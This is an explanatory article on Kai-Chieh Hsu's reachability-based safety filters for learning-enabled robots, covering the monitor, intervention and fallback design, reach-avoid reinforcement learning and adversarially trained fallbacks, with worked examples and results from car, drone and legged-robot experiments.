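# Kai-Chieh Hsu's work on reachability-based safety filters and what it means for AI safety

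## Why pair a learned controller with a safety filter?

Kai-Chieh Hsu is a robotics and machine-learning researcher who develops methods to prevent catastrophic failures in robots with learned controllers. He earned a degree in electrical engineering from National Taiwan University in 2019, began a doctorate at Princeton University that autumn, and joined Jaime Fernández Fisac's Safe Robotics Lab a year later. He received his PhD in May 2024 for a thesis titled *Scaling Full-Stack Safety for Learning-Enabled Robot Autonomy*, and has been a research scientist at the self-driving company Nuro since July 2024. On his website, Hsu describes the thesis as a set of algorithms that scale to complicated systems, handle difficult deployment conditions and "prevent unwarranted conservativeness", which means robots giving up useful behaviour for no good safety reason. His technical papers, written with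 Fisac and other co-authors, concern robots such as cars, drones and walking machines.

Hsu's work centres on the safety filter, a runtime process that monitors a system's proposed actions and changes those that could lead to a catastrophic failure. A task policy, the controller that pursues the assigned job, proposes the actions. This policy may be a neural network that nobody can fully analyse, so the filter is meant to make the robot's safety independent of it.

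### Failure sets and safe sets

A robot's state is the set of quantities, such as positions, speeds and joint angles, that suffice to predict how the robot and its surroundings will move next. At every control cycle, many times a second, the robot applies a control (or action), such as a motor torque. The next state depends on the current state, the control and a disturbance, an input the controller does not choose, such as wind. A policy is a rule that picks a control for each state.

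Designers mark out a failure set, the states the robot must never enter, and usually encode it with a safety margin g, a number that is negative exactly when the state is a failure. A state outside the failure set is still unsafe if the robot can no longer avoid failure. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review published in an Annual Reviews journal in 2024, gives the example of a drone that has hit nothing yet but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. The safe set therefore contains only the states from which some policy can keep the robot out of the failure set forever.

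A computer can't check an infinite future step by step, so control engineers use invariance. They look for a region that contains no failures and a policy that keeps the system in that region from any state inside it. The system can then follow the policy forever without failing. A safety filter keeps a safety-oriented controller of this kind, called a fallback policy, available and can switch to it.

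A car approaching a wall shows how a task policy and a safety filter work together. The car travels at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, or 100/10 = 10 m. (*Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, by Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), uses the same formula and braking rate in a worked example.) The car starts 12 m from the wall, its computer makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, and its task policy always proposes to coast. Each cycle of coasting brings the car 1 m closer to the wall, so after two cycles it has 10 m left, exactly enough to stop. A third cycle would leave 9 m, and even with full braking from there the car would hit the wall at about 3 m/s. The filter therefore rejects the third proposal and brakes. The car is then at the edge of the safe set, so the filter rejects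 every further proposal to coast until the car has stopped at the wall. A real design would add some clearance.

If g is the distance to the wall, its values along the coasting path are 12, 11, 10 and 9 m, which give no warning. The safety value function V is the worst margin that the best controller can guarantee from a state. At the same points, V is 2, 1, 0 and −1. A state is safe if V is zero or more.

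### The case for separating safety from the task

Hsu and his co-authors begin by criticising both of the usual ways to build a controller. Model-based methods derive a controller from equations of motion and can come with a proof, but they scale and generalise poorly. Learned controllers can handle complicated robots, but they tend to lack well-understood guarantees and can fail unexpectedly. Testing can't easily make up for the missing guarantees. Hess and colleagues, control engineers in Karlsruhe, cite estimates that validating an automated car by driving alone would take hundreds of millions of miles, because dangerous situations are rare and highly varied.

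Writing safety into the training objective is also not enough. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect reward, and its common "constrained" form adds a limit on expected safety violations. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a policy can stay within such a limit on average and still sometimes crash.

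The review proposes splitting the job between a learned controller and a safety filter. An action is permitted if it keeps the next state inside the safe set under every disturbance in the assumed range. A perfect filter passes every permitted action unchanged and replaces every other action with a permitted one. Proposition 1 of the review shows that such a filter exists in principle, and that it turns the problem of finding the best policy among those that never fail into the problem of finding the best policy for the filtered robot, with no safety condition attached.

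A safety filter does not change a policy that proposes only permitted actions, so it rules out no safe behaviour. It makes any other policy safe. The best achievable performance on the filtered robot therefore equals the best safe performance on the original. The filter's designer does not need to know the task, and the task policy's designer can ignore safety. One filter can serve many tasks on the same robot, and it can also guard a task policy during training, when many of the policy's proposed actions are bad.

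### Monitor, intervention and fallback

Perfect filters are rarely achievable, so the review also includes a theorem that covers imperfect ones. Hsu and colleagues divide a filter into a monitor, an intervention scheme and a fallback policy. The monitor checks the proposed action. It may evaluate a function such as V at the state the action leads to, or run a rollout, which simulates what happens if the robot takes the action once and then switches to the fallback policy.

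The intervention scheme determines what replaces a rejected action. The simplest scheme switches to the fallback, while others search for the acceptable action closest to the proposed one. Hess and colleagues compare the two styles on a car approaching an obstacle at 6 m/s. Their switching filter does not intervene until the last safe moment, 3.6 m from the obstacle, and then brakes at full force. Their alternative uses a control barrier function, which limits how fast the remaining margin may shrink. By their equations, it starts braking gently at about 6.6 m.

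The theorem requires the monitor to accept an action only if the current state is not a failure and, under every disturbance in the assumed range, the action leads to a state from which the fallback policy would avoid failure forever. Suppose the robot starts in such a state. If the monitor accepts the task policy's proposed action, the requirement ensures that the next state has the same property. If the monitor rejects it, the filter applies the fallback's action instead. The next state still has the property, because a policy that stays safe forever from one state also stays safe forever from any state its first step leads to. The same argument applies at every later cycle, and no state with this property is a failure, so the robot never fails. The proof also covers filters that adjust the proposed action rather than switch to the fallback's, as long as the adjusted action passes the monitor.

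A cautious monitor might reject the fallback's action even in a state where the fallback is safe. The filter must then apply the fallback anyway, though the review's formal definitions leave this implicit.

The proof holds for any task policy, whether excellent, untrained or hostile. The fallback may never run, since the filter only has to keep it available. It can also be as simple as braking, as in one of the review's corollaries. That corollary covers a robot that moves through an unmapped but static environment, knows its own position and dynamics exactly, and has sensors that never mistake an obstacle for free space. The filter allows an action only if the robot could still stop afterwards, within a set number of steps and inside space it has already found to be free. This guarantees safety from any start at rest in known free space.

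A poor fallback limits what the robot is allowed to do. If the fallback can rescue the robot from only a few states, the monitor has to reject many proposals that would be acceptable with a better fallback. This is the practical reason for learning fallbacks, even when nobody can prove in advance that the learned controller is good.

### Does a guarantee demand absolute safety?

Hsu and colleagues argue that a rigorous safety guarantee specifies the circumstances in which a particular system will not suffer a particular class of failure. They borrow the term "operational design domain" from autonomous driving to describe the stated conditions under which a system is required to work safely. These may cover weather, terrain, time of day or the behaviour of nearby drivers. Because guarantees are conditional in this way, they consider it a fundamental misreading to complain, as critics often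 do, that such guarantees aim at "absolute safety" and so set a standard no real machine can meet.

For the car above, the domain includes a wall that does not move, an accurate distance reading and brakes that deliver 5 m/s². On a wet road where the brakes delivered only 4 m/s², the stopping distance would be 12.5 m, and the car would have been unsafe from the start. The filter would still let it coast twice, because its calculation uses 5 m/s².

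The conditions can also be statistical. The review accepts a small probability of failure for a robot vacuum cleaner, where mishaps are tolerable if they are rare enough. For cars, it leans towards guarantees that hold for every disturbance within a bound, because many critical events are so unlikely that a statistical assessment can miss them.

The reply answers the complaint logically, but it shifts much of the work to whoever specifies the domain. Hess and colleagues examine that work in terms of industrial safety standards, which treat risk as a product of how often hazardous behaviour occurs, how likely it is to produce a critical event, how likely that event is to escape control, and how likely severe harm then is. A filter mainly reduces the chance that a critical event escapes control. With real sensors and models, it cannot bring that chance to zero, which would require complete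 and accurate knowledge of the system. Identifying the hazards and validating the domain remain separate jobs, and Hess and colleagues warn that certifying the safe set can take as much effort as validating the original controller. They consider it an open question whether filters save any certification work overall.

### Why filters can make robots timid

Finding some safe set is usually easy. A robot that stands still in a static room will hit nothing, but the review notes that it may not satisfy some customers. In less extreme cases from practice, early social robots froze among pedestrians, and prototype autonomous cars took the off-ramp after failing to find a safe merge onto a moderately busy motorway. Filters cause this kind of overcaution when designers settle for a safe set much smaller than the true one, or when they assume that everyone nearby will act in the worst possible way.

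A perfect filter would solve the first of these problems, since it intervenes only when an action would take the robot out of the full safe set. To build one, engineers must compute V over the whole state space. The standard method, dynamic programming on a grid, works backwards in time from the margin g and finds the best control against the worst disturbance at every grid point. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 50 grid points per variable, two variables need 2,500 points, six need about 16 billion, and twelve need more than 10²⁰. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous variables, which is too few for a walking robot. Even where V is available, a task policy that keeps trying to leave the safe set will trigger intermittent overrides that make the robot's motion jerky ("chatter").

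So the separation argument holds exactly for a filter that engineers can rarely build. How far it holds for practical filters is partly an empirical question, and most of the evidence is about learning.

### What happens when a policy learns behind a filter

Many researchers have suspected that overriding a policy during training must hold back what it can learn. Oh and colleagues, among them Fisac and Haimin Hu but not Hsu, prove that a perfect filter need not do so. They treat the filter as part of the environment: the policy proposes an action, the filter corrects it if necessary, and the policy learns from whatever follows. Their theorem makes three claims:

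- Every training run stays inside the safe set, whatever the learning algorithm proposes.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges on the filtered one.
- A policy within some small amount ε of the best possible reward in the filtered environment is, when deployed with the same filter, within ε of the best policy that never fails.

The last claim makes Proposition 1 precise for reinforcement learning. A perfect filter can output every permitted action and no others, so the filtered problem and the safety-constrained problem have the same equations for the best long-run reward, and the same solution.

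The result depends on demanding assumptions: a perfect filter must exist and stay fixed, every episode must begin inside the safe set, rewards must be bounded, and neither the rewards nor the dynamics may change over time. It also concerns only the policy that training approaches in the limit and gives no rate of learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Action Projection*, Markgraf and colleagues (2026) studied one thing that can slow learning, "action aliasing", in which a filter maps many different unsafe proposals onto the same safe action and so blurs the signal the policy learns from. They found it less harmful when the filter is part of the environment, as in the set-up of Oh and colleagues, than when it is part of the policy, and remedies helped in both cases.

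Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark. In one, the car drives to a goal among four pillars, and in the other it circles quickly inside a walled square. The tasks have 40 or more observed quantities, too many to compute an exact filter, so they learned a fallback policy and an approximate V and built two filters from them. The rollout filter simulated up to 100 steps ahead and checked that the car could come to a stop. It allowed no violations in training on either task across five random seeds. The filter that relied on the learned V alone allowed some, though fewer than two standard methods without a filter. Final rewards matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods. Neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense, so the experiments show that an approximation was good enough on two fairly simple tasks where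 stopping is always safe.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) extends the question to competition. Haimin Hu is an author, but Hsu again is not. Two four-legged robots face each other on a 5.2 by 3 metre field, each trying to reach the other's line first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Wu and colleagues prove that if both robots have perfect filters, any equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game among safe policies, so neither robot can do better by switching to another safe policy. The proof does not cover an opponent willing to break the safety rules.

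In simulation, they compared robots that used a learned filter in both training and play with robots trained by other methods. They then gave those other robots the same filter, but only at deployment. The table shows results for two of the four other training methods, in the symmetric game just described and in an attack-and-defence version.

| Training method | Filter | Symmetric: wins / safe episodes | Attack–defence: wins / safe episodes |
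|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' method | Training and deployment | 76.5% / 90.0% | 77.5% / 87.9% |
| Episode ends at a violation | None | 56.0% / 84.2% | 68.1% / 69.7% |
| Episode ends at a violation | Deployment only | 51.3% / 87.6% | 46.0% / 69.1% |
| Adaptive penalty for violations | None | 37.2% / 69.1% | 63.0% / 67.6% |
| Adaptive penalty for violations | Deployment only | 44.6% / 91.5% | 49.5% / 75.7% |

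Adding the filter only after training made all four alternatives safer in the symmetric game and changed their win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points. It did worse in attack and defence, where the robots whose training episodes had ended at each violation lost about a third of their wins and became no safer. According to Wu and colleagues, late filtering gave weak results because these policies had never learned to work with a filter, so they kept proposing unsafe actions and the filter constantly overrode them. This limits how far the task policy can be separated from the filter in practice. The policy needs no description of the filter and no extra safety reward, but it does need to train with the filter it will later run with.

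Wu and colleagues also ran their robot against a human opponent ten times in each role, which is a small sample. It scored in 70% of its attacks and held out in 70% of its defences, with safe rates of 80% and 90%, and the best alternative managed 50% and 60%. The safe rates matter more for the general argument, because a perfect filter would have prevented every avoidable violation, and even in simulation the learned one allowed at least one in roughly a tenth of episodes. Wu and colleagues list guarantees for imperfect filters as an open problem.

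## How is the fallback controller learned from reach-avoid games?

A filter can permit more when its fallback policy can rescue the robot from more states. In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021), joint first authors Hsu and Vicenç Rubies-Royo, with Claire Tomlin and Fisac, derived an equation that lets a computer learn such a policy by trial and error in simulation. The equation adapts Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, an older method from control theory that is accurate but only works for systems with few state variables.

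### Safety as a game

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability treats safety as a game between the controller and the disturbance, which may include wind and another car's steering. The score is the smallest safety margin g at any future time. The controller tries to maximise this score, and the disturbance tries to minimise it. The safety value function V is the score when both play perfectly. The rules slightly favour the disturbance by letting it react to the controller's current move. However, it may not use information about future moves, as Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026) explain in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*.

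The smallest margin from now on is either the present margin or the smallest one still to come. For a state x, control u and disturbance d, this gives

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(next state) }.

In continuous time the rule becomes a partial differential equation, which engineers usually solve on a grid. As described above, the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about five variables, close to the six given in the later review. Describing a car moving at constant speed on a flat surface takes three variables, two for position and one for heading, so a game between two such cars takes six. Some methods can handle more variables by splitting a system into parts or using special structure in its equations, but they still need a model of the system.

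### Adding a target

The safety game never ends, whereas a reach-avoid problem requires the robot to reach a target set without first entering the failure set. If the target contains only states where staying safe is easy, such as standing still in a static room, a simulation can stop as soon as the robot arrives. The target has to be chosen carefully because a reach-avoid solution guarantees nothing after arrival, as Li, Gong and Herbert (2025) stress in *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability*.

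Reaching the target and avoiding failure have to be solved together, because a system may be able to do either one but not both. A delivery robot might be able to avoid a staircase by staying put, but have no way to reach its charger except by driving down the staircase.

### Why summed rewards fit badly

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards. The requirement to reach a target without ever failing is not naturally a sum, because one collision ruins a run however well the rest of it goes. Designers can approximate the requirement with a bonus for arriving and a penalty for failing, but they have to get the sizes right. Suppose each step in the target adds 1 to the score and each step inside an obstacle subtracts 0.1. A route that spends three steps inside an obstacle and one in the target scores 0.7, while a robot that avoids obstacles but never arrives scores 0, so training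 will favour the route with the collision.

Hsu and colleagues tested rewards of this kind on a simulated point that drifts steadily upwards and can only steer sideways. With a penalty of 1, the learner succeeded from roughly the right starting positions, but its paths often ran close to the obstacles. With a penalty of 0.1, it learned much more slowly than their reach-avoid method. In a second layout, with two thin obstacles, the summed-reward learner failed to steer around them when it started in the central region below, even when each collision ended the training episode. The reach-avoid method made mistakes only near one edge of the successful region.

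The comparison is flawed because the two learners used different discount factors. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward by this factor, γ, which is slightly below 1, for every step of delay. The summed-reward learner used γ = 0.95 and the reach-avoid learner used 0.9999. At 0.95, a reward 60 steps away keeps only about 5% of its value, which may explain part of the gap.

An additive reward can still encode a reach-avoid objective. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) constructs one whose expected total is exactly the probability of reaching the target without failing. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* that learning from a reward given only on arrival is still hard, because the learner receives no useful signal until it first reaches the target. Margins avoid this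 problem because they can measure at every state how far the robot is from the target and from failure.

### The reach-avoid equation

Alongside g, the 2021 method uses a target margin l, which is zero or more exactly when the robot is inside the target. For a given path and arrival time, the score is the smaller of l on arrival and the lowest g up to that moment. The score is zero or more only if the robot arrives without having failed. V is the score for the best path and arrival time. The original paper uses the opposite signs, so its successful states have values of zero or less.

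At any state x the robot can either count itself as arrived, which scores min{l(x), g(x)}, or move on, which scores the smaller of g(x) and the value of the next state. Taking the better option gives

V(x) = min{ g(x), max{ l(x), max over u of V(next state) } }.

This equation is unsuitable for learning as it stands because it can have many solutions. For a robot stuck outside the target with g = 1 and l = −1, the equation becomes V = min{1, max{−1, V}}, which every number from −1 to 1 satisfies. The correct value is −1, but a learning algorithm initialized at 0.5 would stay there and keep predicting that the robot will reach the target.

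Hsu and colleagues fix this with a form of discounting. They treat γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step. If it ends, the robot scores whatever its current position is worth:

V(x) = γ · min{ g(x), max{ l(x), max over u of V(next state) } } + (1 − γ) · min{ l(x), g(x) }.

For the stuck robot, the only solution is now −1, and the solution is unique in general too. Take two guesses at V that differ by at most 1 at every state. Taking minimums and maximums cannot widen the gap, and only the first term, which has weight γ, depends on the guess. The guesses therefore differ by at most γ after one update and γ² after two, and the gap keeps shrinking toward zero. Such an update is called a contraction. The paper uses this property to prove that Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of the value of each control in each state, converges to the right answer. The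 proof requires a finite table and a learner that keeps trying every control in every state, and it does not cover neural networks.

Discounting also makes the exact solution conservative. An early ending can never improve the score, because a robot that could still reach the target gets no credit for it. The discounted V is therefore never higher than the true one, so any state it classifies as a success is one. The avoid-only equation that Fisac and co-authors published in 2019 lacks this property, since its score for an early ending is the current safety margin, which may be high just before an unavoidable crash. With γ = 0.8, a state with g = 5 that leads inevitably to permanent failure at g = −1 gets 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 5 = 0.2, and is wrongly classified as safe.

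A small example shows the drawback of this caution. A robot moves from A to B and then to the target. The safety margin is 1 throughout, and l is −2 at A, −1 at B and 1 in the target.

| γ | V(target) | V(B) | V(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.68 |

At γ = 0.9, the value of A is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.52, so the method accepts it. At γ = 0.6, the value is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.68, so the method wrongly excludes A, which is two safe steps from the target. The value changes sign at about γ = 0.78. Hsu and colleagues prove that the accepted set can only grow as γ rises and that, under mild conditions, it approaches the true set as γ approaches 1. But starting with a high γ makes learning very slow, so in some experiments they began at 0.8 and halved the distance to 1 after every twentieth of the training.

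### How often the learned values were wrong

For most of their tests, Hsu and colleagues replaced the table with neural networks and compared the networks' predictions with what happened when they simulated the learned policy. Two tests used a Dubins car, a simple model of a car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The car had to reach an inner circle without leaving an outer one. The third test used a lunar lander from a standard set of benchmarks. In the fourth, an attacking car had to reach a target before an identical defending car caught it.

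| System | State variables | False successes | False failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins car, tighter turns | 3 | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Dubins car, wider turns | 3 | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar lander | 6 | 20% | 4% |
| Attack-defence game | 6 | 23.3% | 6.7% |

A false success is a state from which the network predicts success but the learned policy fails. This is the dangerous error for a safety filter, because the filter would let the robot enter a state its fallback cannot handle. The exact solution would make no such errors, so the neural approximation lacks the theorem's guarantee. In all four tests, false successes were the more common error.

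Grids also stop being practical at roughly six variables, so these experiments provide little evidence about how far the method scales. Better evidence came later, mostly from other groups. In the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) list a 2022 method based on learned reachability that handled 112 state dimensions, including lidar readings.

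### Simulating an untrusted oracle

As a remedy, Hsu and colleagues propose treating the learned fallback policy as an "untrusted oracle", whose guidance for reaching the target the filter checks before relying on it. When a task policy proposes an action, the filter simulates that action followed by the learned fallback. If the simulated robot reaches the target without failing, the filter allows the action. Otherwise it applies the fallback.

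This check no longer depends on the network's estimate of V. If the simulator is accurate, the false-success rate is zero by construction, because the simulation shows what the available fallback will do. For the two Dubins cars, false failures remained at 4.8% and 2.5%. The rollout filter that Oh and colleagues later tested works the same way.

The check becomes weaker when the outcome depends on an opponent, because the simulator must also assume what the opponent will do. In the attack-defence game, Hsu and colleagues first simulated the learned attacker against the learned defender. They then held the attacker's policy fixed and searched for better defences. They divided 50 time steps into ten intervals and tried all 59,049 combinations of the defender turning left, turning right or going straight in each interval. If the worst case for the attacker was still undecided after 50 steps,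 they searched again from where it ended.

The search overturned 33% of the attacker wins predicted by the first simulation. Since these predictions had already passed a simulation, the errors came from the assumed opponent. In one case the learned defender chased the attacker, while the search found that it could block the way to the target. Other successful defences used odd manoeuvres that led to situations that were rare in the network's training. The defender had to hold each move for five steps, so a finer search might have overturned more wins. Only 1.2% of predicted losses turned out to be wins, and in those cases the attacker barely escaped. Hsu and other co-authors later trained fallbacks against a learned disturbance, which addresses this weakness more directly.

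### Smoother intervention

*Fast, Smooth, and Safe* (Kumar, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) combines reach-avoid analysis with a control barrier function to avoid the abrupt corrections of a switching filter. Engineers often have to design a control barrier function by hand, and the result tends to be overcautious. The 2023 method computes one while the robot is moving, which is why the paper calls it "implicit".

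At every control cycle, differential dynamic programming takes a trial trajectory, approximates the system's behaviour near it, and repeatedly improves the controls. This gives a fallback plan and an estimate of V around the current state. The target is the set of states from which full braking with fixed steering brings the car to a safe stop. The filter then looks for a control that is close to the task policy's proposal and does not let V fall too fast.

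Kumar and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a Dubins car and on a car model with five state variables. With a simple task policy, a switching filter needed an extra limit on the car's heading to prevent U-turns. The barrier version always completed the track, and its corrections were smoother, though they became jerkier when limits on heading and road edges interfered with each other. The method uses neither grids nor neural networks, but it optimises around a single trajectory, so it may miss a better escape route.

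### Later reach-avoid equations

Several later papers change the discounting so that it no longer excludes good states. *Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced a value function whose sign shows whether the robot can reach the target safely. In *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, Li, Lee, Tomlin and colleagues (2024) paired a new value function with methods for certifying the learned set after training. They tested it in a drone-racing experiment with 12 state variables, twice as many as in the largest 2021 tests.

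Li, Gong and Herbert shrink future margins directly instead of imagining an early ending. Multiplying a margin by a positive number never changes its sign, so the accepted set is exact at any discount, even against the worst disturbance. If margins in the chain above are multiplied by 0.6 at each step, A scores 0.36 and the method correctly accepts it. In a learned version, a small network error could confuse a robot that stays safe but never arrives, which scores zero, with one that will arrive after many steps, which scores just above zero. Li, Gong and Herbert solved their three-variable example numerically, without learning. For problems that involve only reaching or only avoiding, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* that a similar form of discounting gives the learning update and the Hamilton-Jacobi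 equation the same solution.

Other work changes the task. Pan and colleagues allow for random events and derive a value that gives a lower bound on the probability of success. Discounting can make this bound very pessimistic. For example, at γ = 0.99, a policy certain to succeed after 200 steps gets a bound of only 13%. They therefore add a correction for long tasks, which introduces an approximation. Hirsch and colleagues extend the equation to tasks that a robot can complete either by reaching a target before a deadline or by being in a specified set at the deadline, provided it stays within its constraints until then.

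Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, including Fisac (2026), go further in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* by dropping the separation between task and safety. Their method learns a single policy from a value function that counts task reward only up to a cap set by the policy's own safety value. They report almost no safety violations in simulation. However, their convergence analysis covers only finite sets of states and actions, while the tests used neural networks.

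## How do the filters cope with model error and unfamiliar conditions?

On the wet road described earlier, the car needs 12.5 m to stop, but its safety filter doesn't brake until the wall is 10 m away, so the car hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. The filter's logic is sound, but its model of the brakes is wrong. Hsu and his co-authors have worked on two kinds of guarantee for such cases, robust and probabilistic.

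### Robust and probabilistic guarantees

A robust guarantee covers every disturbance within a stated bound. The car's designer might assume the brakes deliver anything from 4 to 6 m/s². The filter must then start braking 12.5 m from the wall, even on days when the car could have stopped in just over 8 m. A wider bound covers more errors but leaves fewer situations that the filter can certify as safe. If the brakes could be as weak as 2 m/s², the filter must start braking 25 m from the wall. If the bound includes total brake failure, no car moving towards a wall is safe at any distance.

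A probabilistic guarantee covers new conditions that come from the same source as the ones used in training, and it allows some rate of failure. An engineer might try the car on 1,000 randomly chosen roads and calculate how often it would crash on others like them. The engineer doesn't have to specify in advance how weak the brakes can get. But the guarantee doesn't extend to a different kind of road, and it describes an average, so the car may still crash on any particular road.

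In *Gameplay Filters*, Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) defend robust filters for machines that could hurt people. They point out that engineers certify a lift for all loads up to 300 kg, not for 95% of them. They also argue that worst-case analysis is not inherently too cautious, because the designer chooses which conditions it covers.

### Training a fallback against an adversary

To make the fallback policy robust, *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2023) trains it against a learned adversary that controls the disturbance and tries to make the robot fail. This method approximates the safety game from the previous section.

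The method trains three neural networks in simulation: one estimates the safety value, one is the fallback policy and one is the adversary. It updates the value estimate and the adversary more often than the fallback policy, so that the adversary stays close to its best reply. This preserves the adversary's advantage of reacting to the controller's current move.

A fallback trained only against the latest adversary may not learn to beat others. The training algorithm therefore keeps a leaderboard of strong fallbacks and adversaries from earlier in training. From time to time it adds the current pair, plays them against the others, and drops the fallback and the adversary with the worst records. Each training episode uses an adversary drawn at random from the leaderboard, weighted towards those that win most often.

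A common alternative, domain randomisation, trains the policy under random disturbances. In Hsu and colleagues' simulations of a small race car, policies trained this way quickly became unsafe as the disturbances grew. The fallback trained against the strongest adversary came close to the exact solution. Nguyen and colleagues' explanation is that the more ways a disturbance can vary, the less likely random sampling is to find the worst combination.

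### Checking every disturbance at runtime

Neither learned player is perfect, but their mistakes have different consequences. A weak fallback makes the filter reject more actions than necessary. A weak adversary can make it accept an action that some other disturbance would turn into a crash. ISAACS therefore uses the learned fallback at runtime as an "untrusted oracle", as in the 2021 work, but replaces the adversary with a calculation that covers every disturbance in the bound. At each control cycle, the filter does the following:

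1. It simulates the proposed action and then the fallback for a fixed number of steps, H, without any disturbance. This gives a reference path.
2. It approximates the robot's dynamics near that path with linear equations, and derives a tracking controller that steers the robot back whenever something pushes it off.
3. It computes the forward-reachable set for each step, which contains every state the robot might occupy. Deviations carry over from the previous step, partly corrected by the tracking controller. The new disturbance and the error of the linear approximation add to them.
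4. It accepts the action if these sets, enlarged by the size of the robot's body, never touch the failure set and the tracking controller stays within the robot's control limits. Otherwise it uses the tracking controller from the last successful check.

Without the tracking controller, deviations would accumulate. If a disturbance can shift a robot by 0.1 m per step, the robot could be 5 m off its path after 50 steps. If the controller removes a fifth of the deviation at every step, the deviation never exceeds 0.5 m.

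Hsu and colleagues prove that after a successful check, the robot stays safe for at least H + 1 steps under any disturbance within its bound. Each further success restarts the count, but if the count runs out before another check succeeds, the theorem no longer applies. A designer can remove this time limit by also requiring the reachable set to end inside a terminal safe set, where a known controller can keep the robot safe forever.

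### The race-car test

The race car has five state variables: two for position, and one each for speed, heading and steering angle. With so few variables, Hsu and colleagues could compute the exact solution on a grid and test each filter against the true worst disturbance. They used 395 starting states and averaged the results over three training runs.

| Filter | Safe runs |
|---|---|
| Robust check, 50 steps ahead | 100% |
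| Simulated match against the learned adversary | 99% |
| Learned value alone | 94% |
| Learned value with a hand-tuned threshold | 100% |

The hand-tuned filter intervened whenever the learned value fell below 0.05 instead of zero. It matched the robust check in this test and intervened about as often, but no proof supports it, and the threshold would be difficult to tune before a real deployment. The drawback of the robust check, according to Nguyen and colleagues, is that it made five times as many overrides as the exact grid-based filter.

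The perfect score covers only starting states that Hsu and colleagues selected because the task policy would fail from them but the learned fallback would survive the worst disturbance. The test therefore measures whether each filter hands over control in time. It leaves out states from which the fallback could not keep the system safe. In a separate comparison, the fallback failed from 10.4% of the states from which the exact controller stayed safe.

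The implementation also departs from the theorem, which needs a bound on the linear approximation's error at every step. In the experiment, Hsu and colleagues instead widened the disturbance bound by 5% to allow for this error. The proof applies to the implemented filter only where that allowance was large enough.

### One imagined match for a walking robot

A full model of a four-legged robot has about 36 state variables, far too many for a grid. Earlier filters for such robots used simplified models that are accurate only near a normal walking gait, so they stopped working when something knocked the robot out of that gait. Nguyen and colleagues built a filter that can use the full model because it does not check every disturbance.

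Their "gameplay filter" simulates a single match in which the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the learned fallback, while the learned adversary attacks throughout. The filter accepts the action if the simulated robot, without falling, reaches a stable stance within a set number of steps. A separate controller can then hold that stance. One match is enough if the learned adversary is the strongest possible opponent, because a fallback that beats the strongest opponent also beats every other one. A simulation can take longer than a control cycle, so the filter may decide only once every few cycles.

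The two players again train against each other, but with the reach-avoid equation. This mattered on the real robot, where fallbacks trained only to avoid failure overreacted and flipped the robot over before anyone had pulled it. In simulation, the reach-avoid filter stayed 100% safe even with a lookahead of only ten steps, because a short lookahead makes it intervene more often. A filter that only checked for a fall within the lookahead became less safe as the lookahead got shorter.

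Nguyen and colleagues trained the filter for forces of up to 50 N on the robot's torso. They tested it on a Ghost Robotics Spirit S40 by tugging the robot on flat ground and by sending it over irregular terrain that was not used in training. The baselines were the task policy alone and a filter that relied on the learned value.

| Controller | Tugging: safe runs | All tugs withstood | Tugs up to about 55 N withstood | Irregular terrain: safe runs |
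|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gameplay filter | 7 of 10 | 53 of 56 | 33 of 35 | 10 of 10 |
| Learned-value filter | 4 of 10 | 22 of 28 | 10 of 15 | 5 of 10 |
| Task policy alone | 0 of 10 | 6 of 16 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 10 |

In the three failed runs with the gameplay filter, the peak force always exceeded the 50 N bound, though in one case only slightly, at 52.7 N. The terrain result shows some robustness beyond the conditions the filter was trained for, but the filtered robot took about two and a half times as long to cross the terrain as the task policy did in its successful runs. Nguyen and colleagues warn that nobody could reproduce exactly the same tugs for each controller, so the table supports only a rough comparison.

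The gameplay filter kept a second robot, the Unitree Go2, safe in eight of ten runs and failed only at forces above 100 N. Without the filter, the robot fell in every run under the research team's own task policy but stayed safe in seven of ten under the manufacturer's walking controller. The filter therefore made a poor controller about as safe as a good commercial one, but a difference of one run is too small to show that it did better.

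### How much depends on the adversary

The gameplay filter has no guarantee against disturbances that its adversary did not learn. Nguyen and colleagues tested this weakness by training a new adversary to exploit each controller and playing 1,000 simulated games for each pairing. Under random disturbances, the gameplay filter kept the robot safe in 84% to 89% of games. Adversaries trained against the other controllers reduced that to between 35% and 45%, and the one trained against the filter itself reduced it to 3%.

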